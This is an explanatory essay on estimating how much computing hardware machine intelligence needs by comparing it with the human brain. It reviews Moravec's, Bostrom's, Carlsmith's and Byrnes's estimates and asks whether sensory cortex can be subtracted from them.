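# How much brain hardware machine intelligence needs, and whether sensory cortex can be left out of the estimate

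## What does it mean to estimate intelligence in units of brain hardware?

People who try to forecast artificial intelligence have long estimated how much computing a human brain does and compared that with what machines can do, to see how far the machines have to go. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. Twenty years later, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) combined a brain estimate with the growth of processor speed to guess when the hardware would arrive. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is a much longer treatment that drew on conversations with more than thirty experts. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for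 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

Much of the brain processes sight, hearing and touch, and a machine that works on typed mathematics may not need any of that. Some people therefore want to lower the hardware estimate for a machine that only has to reason. To judge whether that is justified, it helps to know what the estimate measures.

### Neurons, synapses and cortex

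The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, its main signalling cells. A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that take in signals from other neurons, and a long axon that carries signals away. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it rises to about −55 millivolts, channels in the cell's membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon.

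At the far end, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions where one neuron's spike affects another neuron. It triggers the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and shift the voltage of the next cell. Synapses vary widely in how much they shift it, and modellers usually represent this with one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

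Synaptic weights change with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change its connections, and so its functions, in response to experience or injury. Bostrom cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with visual input, and the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features.

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles most perception, language and reasoning. Sensory cortex means the areas that in most people mainly process sight, hearing or touch. Visual cortex, at the back of the brain, matters most here. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex at a region called V1, where neurons respond to simple things such as an edge at a particular angle in one part of the visual field. Later visual areas respond to shapes, movement and whole objects. Association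 cortex combines information from several senses and supports memory, language and planning.

The definition includes "mainly" and "in most people" because sensory cortex has other functions and its input can change. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the shorter companion to the long study, points out that visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and that neuroscientists have become less convinced that cortical regions are highly specialised. Cross-modal recruitment is the use of one sense's cortex for another sense or for thought, as when reading Braille activates the visual cortex of people blind from an early age. Sensory substitution is a related technique in which a device delivers the information of one sense through another, for instance by turning camera images into sound.

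### Counting operations

The usual measure of computing speed is floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations rather than a rate. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Published figures for the brain differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

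The mechanistic method estimates the brain's computation by counting its parts and the operations each needs. The simplest way to convert spikes to FLOP is to use synaptic weights. When a spike arrives at a synapse, a program that imitates the receiving neuron can add that synapse's weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. Multiplying the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second by the operations assigned to each, then adding operations for learning and for determining whether each neuron fires, gives an estimate for the whole brain. This method leaves out nearly all of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith's justification is that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it alters the signals the cell sends out, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest.

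The functional method matches one part of the brain to a program that does the same job, then scales up, without counting the brain's components. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, then multiplied the computing power those programs need by 100,000 because the brain is that much larger than the retina.

Both methods usually estimate a speed, but a computer also needs memory to hold the synaptic weights (or whatever takes their place) and bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to where the arithmetic happens. A processor without enough of either sits idle. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who had to regenerate the anatomy of his brain simulation at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights.

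Bostrom thought in 1998 that processing speed would be a tighter constraint than memory. He assumed that a synapse passes about a hundred signals a second and stores about one byte, while computers tend to have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. On those numbers, a computer with just enough memory to store the synapses would be too slow to simulate them. But Carlsmith prefers a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. At one operation per spike, a synapse then needs at most one operation a second for the same byte, so speed is no longer the tighter constraint. Experience with large simulations also suggests that speed is not the main limit. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating brains on the scale of a mammal's.

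Even the FLOP/s figure depends on the chip. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that about 10¹⁴ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second but estimates that running such a model on a graphics processor would take closer to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These chips reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers, and the brain's wiring is sparse, so much of the arithmetic goes into multiplying zeros. The two figures differ a thousandfold without any disagreement about the brain. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processor busy, without much waste, so his figures can't be used directly to specify a particular machine.

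### What the brain does, what would be enough, and the minimum

"The computing power of the brain" can mean at least three different quantities, and arguments about AI slide between them easily.

One is the amount of computation the brain performs. This is probably the murkiest of the three, because brains don't do floating point arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that measures the computing capacity of civilisations in "brain-equivalents", acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer". It uses the brain-equivalent as a reference unit and doesn't claim that a computer with that capacity would reproduce a mind.

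Another meaning is an amount of hardware that would be enough for a machine to match what the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith estimates this amount, requiring only that the machine turn the same sorts of inputs into outputs as good as a person's. The machine may work quite differently inside and need not be conscious. Brain emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues use the term, is a stricter standard because it has to reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail.

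Then there is the minimum, the least that any machine could get by with.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between how much is enough and the minimum needed. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and your only example is an old bridge. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, but not whether a cleverer builder could manage with half. If it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, but asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge isn't useful until you say what you want to know.

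It is therefore easier to show that an amount of hardware is enough, which takes one working design, than to show that it is required, which means ruling out every design that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. For some tasks, the brain has far more hardware than the minimum. Moravec rated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) but put a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation below a millionth of one MIPS. By his numbers, a machine that only had to match a human at arithmetic would need less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the computing power he assigned to the brain. The gap might be much smaller for other tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith interviewed, expected that for at least some of them the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If he is right, a count of the brain's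 parts is better evidence about the minimum than the bridge analogy suggests.

Subtracting sensory cortex lowers the estimate of how much hardware is sufficient. The starting estimate is an amount sufficient for everything a brain does, and the subtraction assumes that a smaller amount is sufficient for some of it. If that assumption is wrong, it doesn't follow that a reasoning machine needs the full amount, since there may be ways to reason that use less hardware and don't resemble a brain without its sensory cortex.

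### Running and training

Running compute is the computation needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the computation needed to produce that system by learning, which involves running it many times and adjusting it repeatedly. ResNet-152, an image classifier Carlsmith uses as an example, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

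A brain estimate in FLOP/s describes the compute needed to run a system rather than to train it. The brain doesn't fit this distinction perfectly, since it learns while it works, and Carlsmith includes learning in his per-second estimate. Forecasters care about the estimate largely for what it implies about training, because a system that needs more compute to run generally needs more to train. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, for example, used his figures as one input to an estimate of when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI.

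The distinction between training compute and running compute matters for sensory cortex because a system could need perception to learn but not afterwards. Bostrom listed a rich flow of sensory input among the requirements for creating a machine that imitates the brain, and suggested cameras, microphones and touch sensors as sources. Someone could therefore leave sensory cortex out of an estimate of running compute but keep it in an estimate of training compute.

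### Which intelligence?

Carlsmith sets a high bar, which is enough computing power for any cognitive task the human brain can perform. His sample tasks are narrower: reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. All three can be given and answered in text. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers more than these tasks, since it requires a mind that far outperforms the most capable people at almost everything, from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with other people.

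The discussion below uses two targets. The text-only target is a system that does mathematics and science by reading and writing text, and leaves anything that needs eyes or hands to someone else. The full-range target is a system that does everything a person does, including physical work such as neurosurgery and fixing a roof.

A human mathematician has to see a page to read it, whereas a computer receives the letters directly, as it already did in 1978, when Moravec described programs that could understand restricted English "given the letter sequence". This difference is a reason to consider leaving sensory cortex out of the estimate for the text-only target. The case for leaving it out is weak for the full-range target, since a machine that fixes roofs has to perceive the roof. Plenty of science falls between the two, such as reading a graph or noticing that something looks odd under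 the microscope. How much of this work a text-only system could do depends partly on what its human colleagues are willing to describe.

### The exclusion argument

The exclusion argument is that sensory cortex can be subtracted when estimating the hardware needed for machine intelligence. One early source is Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). Moravec was attacking the view that computers were already fast enough for true intelligence and lacked only the right concepts. He wrote that this view "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. He was arguing for bigger computers, but if sensing requires so much computation, it is natural to ask how much hardware a machine would need if it didn't sense.

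In three premises, the argument runs:

1. Much of the cortex serves perception.
2. The target abilities do not need that cortex.
3. Hardware needs scale with the tissue kept.

If all three hold, F × (1 − s) is enough computing for the target, where F is an amount sufficient for the whole brain and s is the share of F that goes to sensory cortex.

Anatomy and brain imaging provide the most direct way to test the claim that much of the cortex serves perception. Researchers can map which areas respond to sights, sounds or touch, and measure how much of the cortex those areas cover. But "serves" is a claim about an area's function, which a map of responses in sighted, hearing people may not establish. Studies of what the same area does in people who have never seen are also relevant.

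Testing the claim that the target abilities don't need this cortex requires cases where perception and reasoning can be studied separately, such as people born blind or people who lost cortex to injury or surgery. Sensory substitution provides less direct evidence. If visual cortex can extract shapes from sound, its main function may be to process space rather than sight, and a geometer might use it even with eyes closed. Engineers can also build an AI system trained only on text and test what mathematics it can do. Its success would show that a machine doesn't need vision for a task, but not whether a human brain uses its visual cortex for the same task.

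Whether hardware needs scale with tissue depends partly on whether "tissue" means neurons, synapses, volume or energy use, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. The cerebellum, a structure beneath the back of the cortex, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but about 10% of its mass. The engineering evidence comes from comparing how much hardware artificial systems use for vision and for language with how much of the brain people devote to each. The functional method already depends on something close to the premise that hardware needs scale with tissue, since estimating the hardware for one piece of brain and multiplying up to the whole only works if the rest needs about as much per unit of tissue.

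## How much computation does the whole brain perform?

Most published figures for the whole brain come from the mechanistic method of counting parts and operations. The arithmetic is simple, and people mostly disagree about two inputs, which are how often a synapse receives a spike and how many operations a computer needs to reproduce what the spike does.

### Bostrom's 10¹⁷

Bostrom took 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal, and multiplied them together:

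10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second. Treating a bit as an operation is a loose convention, since bits measure information and not arithmetic, but it accounts for only a factor of five in the result. He thought the true value could be much lower but not much higher. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so the brain may be doing the same work many times over.

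Later evidence has undermined the figure of 100 signals per second more than any other input. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but the average is far lower. According to Carlsmith, recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even those figures may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate for the visual cortex of cats, more than 90% of neurons fire so rarely that a recording could miss them.

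Energy use provides a separate check. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support. He got an average of 0.16 per second for each neuron, or 0.94 if he chose every assumption to keep the estimated energy per spike low. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Lennie could be off by a factor of ten, but an average of 100 spikes per second would require his estimate to be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

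With 0.1 to 1 spike per second, Bostrom's own calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

The figure of 100 can still be defended, though, because Bostrom equates it in a note with a simulation that moves forward in steps of 10 milliseconds. On that reading, the program updates every synapse 100 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived, so the brain's real firing rate doesn't matter. Whether a computer has to update synapses that haven't received a spike explains much of the disagreement between later estimates.

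### Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷

Carlsmith assumes that it doesn't have to. He charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives there:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low figure of one FLOP per spike is for the single addition described earlier. Computers usually do this arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, because the estimates of synaptic precision he collected are all well below 32 bits.

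The high figure of 100 accounts for effects that a single addition leaves out. For example, a spike's effect on the receiving neuron isn't instantaneous, because the channels it opens take time to close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP per spike for this, and Carlsmith rounded up to leave some room for anything else he might have missed.

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. This might look like a trivial extra cost, since the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons. But a synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while a simulated neuron may need checking every millisecond, and the two differences roughly cancel. The cost then depends on how detailed the model of the neuron is:

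- The simple units in artificial neural networks need about one operation per update. At 100 updates a second, 10¹¹ of them need 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, needs 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

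Carlsmith's best guess is that the last of these is overkill.

Learning requires additional computation. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Growing new synapses may be complicated, but it happens so rarely compared with 10¹⁴ spikes a second that it barely affects the total. Carlsmith ends up with at most 100 FLOP per spike for learning too. He adds nothing for other signalling in the brain, such as signalling by glia, the non-neuronal cells. There are about as many glia as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

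The budgets for synapses, firing and learning therefore all have an upper limit of 10¹⁷. Their agreement doesn't confirm that figure, because the ranges are not independent. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and then checked what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are one person's judgments, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower requirements.

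The total depends heavily on the decision to count computation only for spikes. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, before adding any of the complications that the factor of 100 is supposed to cover. The total could also be lower, because groups of thousands of neighbouring neurons often behave as if they had only about ten independent variables. A program that tracked those variables directly might need far less computation than one that tracked the neurons.

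### How complicated is one neuron?

A budget of 100 FLOP per spike may still be far too small if a single neuron does something complicated with its inputs. Branches of a dendrite can produce their own spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2023) measured this complexity in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* by finding how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. The journal *Neuron* published the study in 2021, and earlier versions had circulated since at least 2019. The team needed a network with five to eight layers to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a type common in the cortex. Most of the difficulty came from the interaction between the shape of the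 dendrites and NMDA receptors, which respond to the cell's voltage as well as to incoming chemicals. When the team removed the NMDA currents in an earlier version of the study, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith scaled this up to the whole brain. The seven-layer network in the early version needed roughly 10 million multiply-and-add steps to simulate one millisecond, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range.

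The calculation treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have relatively few synapses. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex lowers the figure to about 3 × 10²⁰. That is still enormous, so it matters more whether the network's size is a good measure of what the neuron does.

There are several reasons to doubt it. The network imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, not a living cell, and the model received random inputs, which may not resemble what a neuron receives in a working brain. Beniaguev and colleagues also described their measure as an upper bound, since a much smaller network might do the same job. And predicting a system can take far more computation than the system itself could perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which nobody could use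 as a supercomputer even though forecasting it may take one.

To get around this last problem, the team proposed an experiment: teach a real cortical neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If it worked, it would be very strong evidence for the high estimates, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work.

The shape of dendrites suggests a lower estimate. A dendrite is a branching tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it, and the number of places where inputs combine can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose an addition takes 1 FLOP and a more complicated operation, such as applying a threshold, takes 10. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold requires 1,010 FLOP. If it has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply a threshold, and it then adds up their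 results and applies a final threshold, it requires 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out a flaw in this argument. It compares the branches with a model that does one operation per input at every time step, whereas his estimate counts operations for inputs only when a spike arrives. If the program has to recalculate each branch every millisecond, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise the estimate by a similar factor. Still, simpler models have predicted the behavior of neurons well. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network could explain 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. But they weren't trying to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, and neuroscientists still disagree about when such precision matters.

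A complete wiring diagram of the human brain, or connectome, would give the number of synapses but wouldn't settle this dispute. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. The map shows which neurons connect, but not everything a neuron does with its inputs.

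### Byrnes's case for at most 10¹⁴

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a much lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023). His standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

He starts from Carlsmith's calculation and picks the low end of nearly every range. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because getting the larger number requires assuming that most neurons have as many synapses as pyramidal cells do. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second, and he allows one FLOP for each. He also finds it plausible that much of what dendrites do is simple logic ("fire if this input and that one are both active"), which a chip can do with less than one FLOP.

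He then argues that even this is far too much, because simulating a machine's parts is a very inefficient way to do what the machine does. A laptop can multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but this takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying them directly and gives the same answer.

In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it exactly in software struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using less exact imitations. A much more detailed program, which simulated every transistor of very old games, couldn't run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer available in 2011.

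Carlsmith makes a similar point with numbers. Someone who didn't know how a V100 graphics processor worked might multiply its 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors by the roughly 10⁹ times a second that each one switches, and estimate that the chip performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It can actually do about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

These examples show that counting parts can greatly overestimate the computation needed, but not by how much it does so for the brain. The people who wrote the fast Super Nintendo programs knew what the console was for and could check their results on the screen. Their programs still needed game-specific patches and a PC with about eight times the original's clock speed. Nobody knows which details of the brain can safely be left out. Byrnes divides his estimate by "maybe" 100 and says he does so without justification. He also makes a small allowance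 for processing that such a system wouldn't need, such as smell.

Applying the factor of 100 to Byrnes's own spike count would lower his estimate to 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s, but he settles on 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level system at human speed, once researchers have had a few years to make the software efficient. At the time, the median forecast for a similar question on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 3,000 times his upper bound.

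Byrnes estimates how much computation a well-designed program would need, so he can be right even if the brain itself performs much more. But his figure depends on people finding that program. He thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force.

### How much does the brain remember?

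A gaming PC would also need enough memory, and the memory estimates are at least as far apart. Bostrom assumes one byte for each of 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which comes to 500 terabytes. Byrnes originally put the information stored in an adult brain at no more than about 10 gigabytes, which is 50,000 times less.

He reached this estimate by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that the model would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it contained perhaps a hundred times as much knowledge about vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on as any one person has. A person would then have about 1 gigabyte of that sort of knowledge. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to 10 gigabytes, which he thought was,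 if anything, too much.

This works out at about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses. The figure may be so low because synapses do calculations as well as storing information, and because the brain may need many copies of the same knowledge. For example, a computer program can use one set of numbers to detect edges in every part of an image, but the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field.

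In June 2024 Byrnes made two corrections. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone could take 3 gigabytes or more. Byrnes also accepted that he had confused the amount of useful information in the brain with its storage capacity. A system that is still learning may need a lot of spare capacity, for instance to track many hypotheses, most of which will turn out to be false.

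Byrnes kept his 75%, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But the corrections matter more for his gaming PC than he suggests. The PC's graphics card can read its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. The card also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit.

### Sparse wiring and memory bandwidth

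Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts of AI based on the brain, made the most detailed objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. He gave the estimate, mentioned earlier, of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running a brain model on a graphics processor. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a small share of even its neighbours, so at least nine in ten entries in the chip's grid of numbers would be zeros. The grid would therefore need 10¹⁵ entries to represent 10¹⁴ synapses, and updating them all 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom also used 100, but here it really is the number of time steps per second, because the chip has to process every entry at each step, including those for silent synapses and for many synapses that don't exist.

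Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, which better chips might solve by skipping the zeros. Cannell also objects that memory bandwidth limits the processor, which is harder to fix with better engineering. A processor has to fetch each synaptic weight from memory before using it. A chip running many copies of a model at once can fetch a weight and use it for all of them, but a chip running a single copy has to fetch about one byte for every operation. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can fetch only 10¹². By this estimate, running one brain-sized model would take about 100 cards, and most of their arithmetic capacity would go unused.

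Byrnes answers that a good program wouldn't store 10¹⁴ weights, because the brain doesn't know that much. Cannell replies that compressing a model can increase the computation it needs. Answering any question with a compact model may require processing everything stored in it, while a larger model may allow the relevant entry to be looked up directly. On this view, the brain can use so little computation because it has so many synapses.

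If that were true, the brain should do much more thinking per FLOP than a compact language model does. Byrnes compared the two, on the rough assumption that one forward and backward pass of GPT-3 is like having a thought. He estimated that this takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a thought uses a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds, and the whole cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain needs 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. Cannell thought GPT-3's figure was closer to 8 × 10¹¹ and the brain's might be as low as 3 × 10¹¹, which would make them about equal. He added that the brain learns language from far less text, and that its extra synapses may make this possible.

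The comparison is too loose to carry much weight, since nobody knows how many passes through a language model equal a thought.

### The limit set by energy

The brain's power use sets an upper limit on the estimate, which we can calculate without knowing how neurons work. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

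Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, because you can't recover two numbers from their sum. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit FLOP, and at about 10¹⁹ if the computer used today's multiplier designs.

This isn't a strict limit on the FLOP needed to match the brain, because the principle applies to erasing information rather than to computing. For example, consider factoring a large number that is the product of two primes. Each such number corresponds to exactly one pair of primes, so in theory a machine could factor it without erasing anything, but an ordinary computer would still need a great many FLOP. If the brain used processes that erased very little, matching it could take more FLOP than the limit allows. Michael Frank, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted,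 thought it possible that some of the brain's processes erase very little.

Most of the experts who discussed the method instead expected that matching the brain would take far fewer FLOP than the number of bits it erases. The brain seems to be far from the physical limit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the minimum. Byrnes gives the example of an axon, which uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike from one place to another. This moves a bit without erasing it, so none of that energy goes to irreversible computation.

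Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by Laughlin's factors gives between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶, which falls inside Carlsmith's main range. This calculation is too crude to count as another estimate, but it casts doubt on the figure of 2 × 10²¹ from the single-neuron networks. If neurons performed that many operations, and each operation erased even one bit, the brain would be running within a factor of four of the thermodynamic limit. It is more likely that the networks describe what neurons do inefficiently.

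The same goes for estimates based on simulating the brain's chemistry. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, has said that simulating every molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. That may well be true, but almost none of it would be computation that the brain uses to think.

### How wide is the range?

Carlsmith's main range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude. Extending it to the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s implied by the single-neuron networks makes it a little over eight. The narrower range seems better because the networks could overstate the computation needed in many ways. Even that range is much wider than the change from halving an estimate, which is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

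## Can the whole brain be estimated from its visual parts?

The functional method starts with a program that already does the job of one part of the brain and scales its computation up to the whole brain, so it avoids the question of how many operations it takes to match a synapse or a neuron. The best-known versions start from the retina or the visual cortex.

### Moravec's retina

The retina is a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million of them, the ganglion cells, send axons down the optic nerve to the brain. Each ganglion cell responds to a small patch of the image and signals whether the light there differs across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, counted this as a million edge and motion detections, which the retina repeats about ten times a second. Robot-vision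 programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina would take:

10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS, or 10⁹ instructions per second. He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

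This comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one.

### Which ratio?

In the 1980s, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons rather than by volume and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch raised his estimate tenfold, although his figure for the retina was still 10⁹.

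A plain ratio of neurons gives an even lower answer. The brain has about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and the retina about 10⁸, so the brain needs 860 times as much computation as the retina, or 8.6 × 10¹¹ instructions per second. That is less than a hundredth of the estimate by volume. Moravec's 10¹³ implies a ratio of 10,000. The neuron ratio gets closer to that if you leave out the rods, the cells that detect dim light and make up most of the retina's neurons.

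The volume of the retina is uncertain too. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square, while Sarpeshkar gave it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large. Carlsmith worked out what each way of scaling does to Moravec's 10⁹:

| Scaled by | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, calculations per second |
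|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

The choice of ratio therefore changes the answer by up to three orders of magnitude. Anders Sandberg, who has studied brain emulation, argued for neuron count because the retina and the brain have such different tissue structures. Moravec defended volume, arguing that the brain can have smaller and more numerous neurons using about the same energy and materials, so their number doesn't mean much. Synapses would be the natural unit if they do most of the brain's computing, as the mechanistic method assumes. But the retina's synapse count comes from a single estimate of about a billion, and Carlsmith couldn't tell where that estimate came from.

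In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### How much does the retina itself do?

Moravec's 10⁹ covers only the retina's detection of edges and movement. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, anticipates where a moving object is going, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

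Estimates based on newer models of the retina are much higher. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the spikes of ganglion cells from the image on the retina. Scaled up to a million ganglion cells, they would need roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Scaling those figures to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

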